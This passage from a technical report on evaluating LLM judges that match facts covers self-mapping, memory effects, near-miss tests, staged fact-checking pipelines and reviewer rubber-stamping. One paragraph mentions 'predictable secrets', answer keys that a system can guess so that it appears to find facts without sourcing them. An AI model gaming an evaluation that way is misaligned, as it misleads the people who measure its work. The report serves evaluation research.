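| Check identifiers and quotations in code | A link or quotation from the reference list is self-mapping. | Real quotations that don't support the fact |

The first two tests need to be run together, because a judge that accepts everything passes the first and one that rejects everything passes the second. When the reference is used as the answer, a link to either copy of the fact gives the right verdict, so self-mapping can be detected only by checking which copy's identifier the judge gave.

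If the Evans fact still counts as covered when the answer is about bridges, the support must come from the reference list or from the judge's memory. To find out which, the evaluator can replace Bill Evans in the reference fact with an invented pianist. The judge can't have learned anything about him, so if the fact still counts as covered, self-mapping is the more likely cause.

A judge that accepts answers because they are on the right topic can easily reject an unrelated answer, so a test for this weakness needs wrong answers on the same topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations, sometimes replacing the cited case and sometimes changing only the page number within the same case. When models missed a wrong page, they accepted the citation because the topic was right. When told to verify that the cited page supported the claim, they caught more errors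 but also raised more false alarms.

The evaluator therefore also needs near misses. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes how to make them. A model picks one value that the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that states or implies it. Five checks then remove cases where the change wasn't clean. In the jazz answer, the evaluator could move Ellington's broadcasts from the Cotton Club to another venue. If a second sentence still placed them at the Cotton Club, the judge could be right to accept the fact, and the case wouldn't test whether it catches errors.

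The judge can still map a reference fact to itself when that fact is re-run on its own, because the fact remains in the prompt. When the identifier check finds a self-mapped link, the code should discard the link and have the judge try again rather than record the fact as uncovered, because a generated fact may cover it.

Every test also needs repeated runs, since verdicts can change by chance. Suppose the judge accepts the Evans fact in all five runs with the full prompt and rejects it in all five runs where the fact is judged alone. If the prompt made no difference, the chance of five acceptances and five rejections splitting this way would be 1 in 252.

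If the verdict stays the same after a suspected cause is removed, that doesn't rule out the cause. When a judge both relies on memory and has a lenient threshold, either fault alone may be enough to produce the wrong match, so removing only one may not change the verdict.

Running the tests in order narrows down the cause of the Evans error. If the link leads to the saxophone sentence, the match disappears when the answer is replaced with an unrelated one, and the match remains when the judge checks the fact alone, then self-mapping, interference and slipped labels are unlikely, and memory alone can't explain the match. The evaluator then adds a sentence to the answer: "This was the saxophonist, not the pianist of the same name." If the judge now rejects the fact, it had missed the difference because of faulty extraction or comparison. If it still accepts the fact, its threshold is probably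 too low, and an explicit rule that every detail must match should change the verdict.

A judge can pass a general test suite and still match facts badly. One such suite, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), reverses the meaning of an output to see whether the verdict flips, then reformats, paraphrases or lengthens the output to see whether the verdict stays the same. *SANE* (Ludwick, 2026) generates tests for the specific criterion a judge applies. On faithfulness to a source, SANE's ranking of 11 judges correlated at 0.85 with their ranking by accuracy against human labels. The harness's rank correlation was 0.10, which is no better than chance with 11 judges. Ludwick has an interest in the result as SANE's developer, but the gap is large enough to favour tests built for fact matching.

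### Tracing errors through a pipeline

The tests above can't distinguish extraction errors from comparison errors, because the model does both steps in one call without showing the intermediate result. Moving extraction into its own call would separate them. It would also be the first step towards a staged pipeline, where the evaluator can read each stage's output. This is how Ardestani and colleagues could tell matches lost in candidate selection from matches rejected at the entailment check.

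*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors that look like search failures can come from later steps. The paper's fact-checker searches for evidence, gives up to eight passages to a judge, and then applies rules in code that can overrule the judge's verdict. In one test, with small collections and evidence that was easy to find, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer. The judge had all the evidence for 33 of them. It gave no definite verdict on 15, and the rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18.

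A better search would not have prevented the wrong verdict on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the judge had not marked any passage as supporting, a rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information".

The rules were meant as a safeguard but lowered accuracy on real-world claims by six points, to 65%. One rule required the judge to have assigned the right stance to at least one passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Checking that a quotation exists is safer because it doesn't depend on the judge's estimate of its confidence. An evaluator should still count how many correct verdicts each rule overturns.

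The weak stage can also change with the task. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave the system the full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and the judge received complete evidence for fewer of the Wikipedia claims. Similarly, a filter that works on ten generated facts may fail on two hundred.

A pipeline takes more work than a single prompt. For 13 reference facts, LongRecall may need up to 26 entailment checks in addition to extraction, while a single prompt needs one call. The evaluator also has to choose the pipeline's thresholds, prompts and embedding model, and a poor choice for any of them can cause new errors.

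Another problem is that later stages often can't repair early mistakes. *The Warrant Gap* points out that a final check can keep, downgrade or rescue what it receives, but can't add a passage that extraction never selected. If the jazz answer had named *Giant Steps* and the extraction step had dropped it, even a perfect entailment check would reject the Coltrane fact. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) warns of the same problem when a system splits a claim into parts, since one badly split or wrongly labelled part can make the final verdict wrong.

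In the fact-checking pipeline of *CAAFC* (2026), some early mistakes can be detected automatically. When search results are unrelated to a claim, the system marks the claim as unverifiable and reports that the evidence is off topic. There is no such automatic signal for misreadings during extraction. In one case, the extracting model added an implication to a claim, and the later stages had no way to detect that it wasn't in the original.

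Losses also compound across stages. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) tests a two-stage method for working out what a user wanted from a record of their interactions. The second stage lost 18% of the facts that had survived the first, and the first lost a similar share. If both stages lose 18%, only 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%, of the facts remain.

But an early fault doesn't always affect the score much. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, split 11 of 120 text segments into claims incorrectly. The experimenters corrected those splits by hand and re-ran the later stages. Scores for the 11 segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged across all 120. Correcting a stage's mistakes and re-running the later stages shows how much the mistakes matter better than counting them does, because a later stage might have rejected a match even if the earlier mistake hadn't lost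 it.

### People who review matches

People who check the judge's matches can miss errors because reviewers often approve what they see. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this the rubber-stamp effect. They cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before forming their own view were more likely to adopt it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. Fatigue and repetition make the effect worse. The TREC assessors avoided it in 2024 by labelling answers without seeing the model's labels.

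If reviewers must see the model's labels, Dietz and colleagues recommend planting some wrong ones to test the reviewers' attention. The results also help estimate how many errors remain. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 30 real ones. There are then about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, so about 20 remain. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Randomly flipping a label may mark a fact as present in the jazz answer when the answer doesn't address it at all, which is much easier to notice than the wrong Bill Evans.

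A reviewer needs to see a sample of rejected facts and the full answer, as well as the recorded matches. In the check of the JANUS judge, a reviewer who looked only at the recorded matches would have found both false matches but none of the 11 missed matches.

The rubber-stamp effect is one of 14 problems that Dietz and colleagues catalogued, each with a way to measure it and a safeguard. Two others directly affect matching. *Black-box labelling* means using one label for a complex judgment, so nobody can tell what the label is based on. The safeguard is to divide the judgment into smaller steps with explicit reasons. *Predictable secrets* are answer keys that a model can guess, so a system can include the expected facts without finding them in its sources. An evaluator can test for this by having a model predict the key.

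The catalogue also covers errors that reviewing single verdicts would not reveal. Dietz and colleagues took 60 search systems from TREC 2024 and re-sorted their results using a model judge's relevance labels. They then scored the new results with the same labels. The judge and human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better for about 8% of pairs before the re-sorting and 18% afterwards. Twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 with the judge's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones. The labels hadn't changed, but the scores became misleading because the re-sorting had used the same labels that were meant to test the systems.

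In her 2026 prototype, Dietz tries to avoid rubber-stamping by having the person act first. An expert reads anonymised answers in random order and highlights a passage or types a note, for example about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado trade. A model rewrites this as a nugget in the form of a question, which the expert can edit. The expert can then preview which answers the judge would credit with the nugget, the sentence it would quote from each, and a grade from 1 (a merely topical reference) to 5. If the matches look wrong, the expert rewords the nugget before using it.

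The preview is good at exposing false matches. It can also expose one kind of missed match, because it shows whether the judge recognises the passage that inspired the nugget. To find other missed matches, the expert has to read the remaining answers. The preview may bring back some of the problem it was built to avoid, since the expert sees the judge's matches before deciding whether they are right. Dietz describes the tool without testing it on users, so its effect on reviewers is unknown. A sensible precaution is to test each reworded nugget on answers the expert has labelled without the preview, because wording that suits the answers on the screen may fail on others.
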